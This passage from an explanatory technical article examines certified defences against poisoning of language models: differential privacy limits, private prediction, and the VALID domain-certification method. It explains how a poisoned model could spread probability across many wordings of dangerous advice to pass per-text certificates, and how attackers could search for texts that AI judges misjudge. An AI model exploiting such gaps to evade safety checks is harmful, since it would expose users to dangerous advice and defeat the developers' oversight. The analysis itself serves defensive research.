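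Real judges also make mistakes. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split generated articles into claims and check each one against Wikipedia. Graduate students also checked some of the claims. The students' agreement with each other on whether the source text supported a claim was 0.57 and 0.73, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model's agreement with the students was only 0.23 to 0.49. Checking facts against a known article is probably easier than spotting every kind of harm, and an attacker can search for texts that a particular judge gets wrong. No judge can catch the undetectable harms that consensus sampling is meant for.

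### Limiting how much the probabilities change

Differential privacy needs no list or judge, because its limit applies to any set of replies, including harmful ones nobody has thought to describe. The limit also covers any later use of the trained model, such as answering prompts that contain a trigger.

The guarantee weakens quickly as more examples are changed. If ε is 1 for one changed example, it is 10 for ten, and the probability of harm can rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A risk of one in a million could then become about 2.2%. With 14 changes, the limit on that risk exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The allowance δ also grows, by a factor of about 12,800 for ten changes, so it has to be tiny to begin with.

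Like the bounds on expected reward, the 2.2% is an average over training runs, so a developer who releases a single model could be unlucky and get one that gives the dangerous advice every time.

The next table shows how many examples could be changed with a one-in-a-million risk still staying below 1%, ignoring δ. A finer calculation for several changes at once might improve these numbers somewhat. The values of 2, 8 and 16 come from real language models described below.

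| ε for one change | Largest increase from one change | Changes that keep the risk below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 92 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 9 |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 4 |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 1 |
| 16 | 8.9 million times | 0 |

To cover the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, ε would have to be below 0.037.

### Language models with a privacy guarantee

Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, from scratch with differential privacy, at an ε of 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). The guarantee covers pretraining, which most of the voting certificates leave out.

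But one change here means one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one document. The training program drew some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. Seven copies of one poisoned document would raise ε to at least 14, which is too large to usefully bound a one-in-a-million risk. Most sources contributed each document at most twice, which gives a factor of about 55. The program also packed documents together and cut them into sequences. Depending on how it did this, inserting one document could change many later sequences, a problem that Levine and Feizi's hash avoids.

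VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models of its size did roughly five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for a recent Gemma model of the same size and 6.0% for GPT-2, from 2019.

Developers can also add the protection when the model answers instead of during training, an approach called *private prediction*. Like partition and aggregation, it usually starts with models trained on disjoint shards. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes the standard design as a noisy vote among these models, which keeps any single record from changing the answer much.

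*Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) replaces the added noise with the randomness of ordinary sampling. For each token, the method picks some of the shard models at random and blends each one's probabilities with those of a public model that never saw the private data. The more a shard model differs from the public one, the smaller its share in the blend. The method then averages the blends and draws a token from the result. With an ε of 8, it predicted text better than private training did. An earlier approach, which mixed a model's probabilities with equal probabilities for every token, needed an ε of about 60 to be practical.

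An ε of 8 would give almost no protection against poisoning if it applied to a single reply, but it covers a long series of tokens. Privacy requires this, because a curious user could combine many answers to learn about one record. A single poisoned reply can do harm by itself, so a poisoning bound only needs to cover that reply. If the budget covers 1,000 tokens, a reply of 100 tokens uses about a tenth of it. Private prediction may therefore protect a single reply much better than the published ε suggests, though Flemings and colleagues do not compute a bound for poisoning. Any such bound would also assume a clean public model.

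This approach may also help with training one student from an ensemble. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (2024) shows how to generate thousands of artificial texts from sensitive ones, with a privacy guarantee for the whole collection. A student trained only on that collection would inherit the guarantee, because training would use only data that is already protected. Unlike a student trained on certified votes, it would not need every training answer to stay exactly the same. But the guarantee would have to cover all the tokens in the collection, so the saving for single replies would disappear.

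### Comparing a large model with a small trusted one

A company that runs a chatbot for cleaning advice may want proof that the chatbot will never explain tax fraud. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) provide such a guarantee, which they call domain certification, in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*. They designed it to protect against malicious prompts, but it also holds if someone has poisoned the large model.

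Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on text about the permitted topic. The large model writes a reply of N tokens, and the program computes the probability that each model gives to it. The guide never sees the user's prompt, so no prompt can change its probabilities. The program accepts the reply only if

large model's probability ≤ 2^(cN) × guide's probability,

where the developer chooses the number c. After T rejected replies, the program refuses to answer.

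The proof is short. A reply that breaks the rule never reaches the user. A reply that satisfies it has, on each try, at most the probability on the right-hand side. Over T tries, the probability of any particular reply is therefore at most

T × 2^(cN) × guide's probability.

Suppose c is 4, T is 1 and the reply has 20 tokens. If the guide gives the tokens of a tax fraud plan an average probability of 1 in 1,024, the limit for that plan is 2^(80 − 200), which is less than one in 10³⁶. If it gives the tokens of ordinary cleaning advice an average of 1 in 8, the limit is above 1, so the rule does not restrict that advice.

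The proof doesn't depend on how the large model was trained, so the limit would hold even if an attacker had written all its training data, including the pretraining text. No voting certificate in the earlier cases allows this. But the developer has to trust the guide. In the medical experiment, Emde and colleagues first trained the guide on a public collection of medical questions and answers, then fine-tuned it on answers from the large model. If the large model had been poisoned, those answers could have poisoned the guide too. A developer who wants protection against poisoning should leave out the fine-tuning step.

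The medical system used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a guide with 184 million parameters. When the developer required a limit of one in 100,000 for each off-topic text in the test set, the system rejected 15% of good medical answers. The share of benchmark questions it could answer correctly fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. A limit of one in ten billion reduced that share to 47.7%.

These limits apply to each text separately. Emde and colleagues suggest that a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic reply a year could aim for a limit of about one in a billion. That works for a single text, but with 1,000 texts at the same limit, the service could give about 300 off-topic replies a year.

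Because of this gap, a poisoned model could still produce dangerous replies. Suppose it chooses evenly among a million wordings of the same dangerous advice, each with a probability of one in a million. If the guide gives each wording a probability of one in a billion, and the rule allows a ratio of 1,000, the program accepts all of them. Every reply is then dangerous, even though the certificate correctly limits each wording to a probability of one in a million.

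The developer could close the gap by allowing the same maximum ratio for replies of every length. The limits then add up to a total probability of harm of at most T times this ratio times the guide's probability of writing something harmful. With one try, a ratio of 1,000 and a guide that writes harmful text once in a million replies, the total is at most 0.1%. But the ratio between the two models' probabilities grows quickly with length. If the large model gives each token of a good answer twice the probability that the guide does, the ratio passes 1,000 after ten tokens. Emde and colleagues let the allowed ratio grow with length for this reason.

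For a cleaning assistant, the method is also better suited to blocking advice on tax fraud than dangerous advice about bleach. A guide trained on cleaning advice has probably read "never mix bleach with ammonia" many times, so it may assign a fairly high probability to "mix bleach with ammonia". Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a small guide may fail to separate similar sentences with opposite meanings. They mention a meal planner that suggested toxic recipes when users entered toxic ingredients. A guide trained on ordinary recipes might well have stopped those, because food recipes, unlike cleaning advice, seldom mention bleach.

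### Harm that poisoning did not cause

A chat model might recommend mixing bleach and ammonia because it learned the wrong association from an unpoisoned warning in its training data. If all the base models made the same mistake, a stability certificate would correctly show that a small attack did not cause the advice, but the advice would be just as dangerous.

Stability and differential privacy guarantees only compare a model with the one that slightly different data would have produced, so they can hold even if both models are bad. The other guarantees apply to the output itself, but they depend on lists, reference answers or assumptions that someone has to supply.

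Protection against poisoning can make ordinary errors more common. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including new ones about AI that it could not have seen. They asked it to write articles on those topics and measured the share of its claims that the original articles supported.

| Training | Supported claims, AI topics | Supported claims, science topics |
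|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

The differences are small, and the one between no privacy and an ε of 16 on AI topics may be due to chance. But these values of ε are far too high to protect against more than one changed sequence. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones, and that a fact must appear several times in the training data before a privately trained model learns it at all. This makes sense, because the training has no way to separate rare facts from rare poison. A warning about an unusual pair of chemicals might appear in only two or three documents, and the noise that hides a few poisoned documents could hide the warning too.

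More noise can therefore make the final guarantee worse. With an ε of 1 and a clean risk of one in a million, ten changes gave a limit of 2.2%. If the developer halved ε but the extra noise raised the clean risk to one in 10,000, the limit would be 1.5%, which is hardly better. Users would also face a hundred times the risk even without an attack.

Ghitu and Wicker note that their certificates don't cover malicious prompts, which can draw harmful advice even from a model trained on clean data.

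### Short answers and long ones

Modest guarantees are most useful when the output is short and easy to check. Ghitu and Wicker imagine an assistant in a financial firm that is about to transfer money to a client. The screen marks which parts of the request have a large certified radius and highlights any weak part in red, so an employee can check it by hand. An account number has only one correct value, so even a certificate that covers a few tokens could protect the part of the request that matters most.

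A developer can also limit the model to a fixed set of answers. The cleaning assistant's base models could vote for one of 200 instructions that a chemist has approved. Poisoning could then lead to an unhelpful choice, but never to new dangerous text. A separate yes-or-no vote could decide whether two products are safe to mix. The assistant could no longer answer questions nobody had planned for, which is a large part of why people use language models, but that may be acceptable in a hospital or a bank.

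Long replies can be harmful without containing any harmful phrase. An assistant might tell the user to spray the counter with bleach and, three paragraphs later, to finish with a window cleaner that contains ammonia. Each instruction is reasonable alone. A reply can also be dangerous because it omits a warning, which a list of forbidden phrases cannot catch. A developer could require certain warnings, but would need to know in advance which questions call for them.

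An attacker can lead readers to favour one company or politician through the examples a report uses, even if every sentence is true, so certifying the report sentence by sentence would not prevent this. Kalai and colleagues say that dividing outputs into safe and unsafe does not capture harm to society or harm that builds up over several interactions. A slight preference for one candidate, for example, may be harmless in one reply but matter a great deal across millions. Differential privacy could in principle limit such a shift without anyone having to define it, but at the values of ε that language models have reached so far, it would do so only against a handful of changed training examples.
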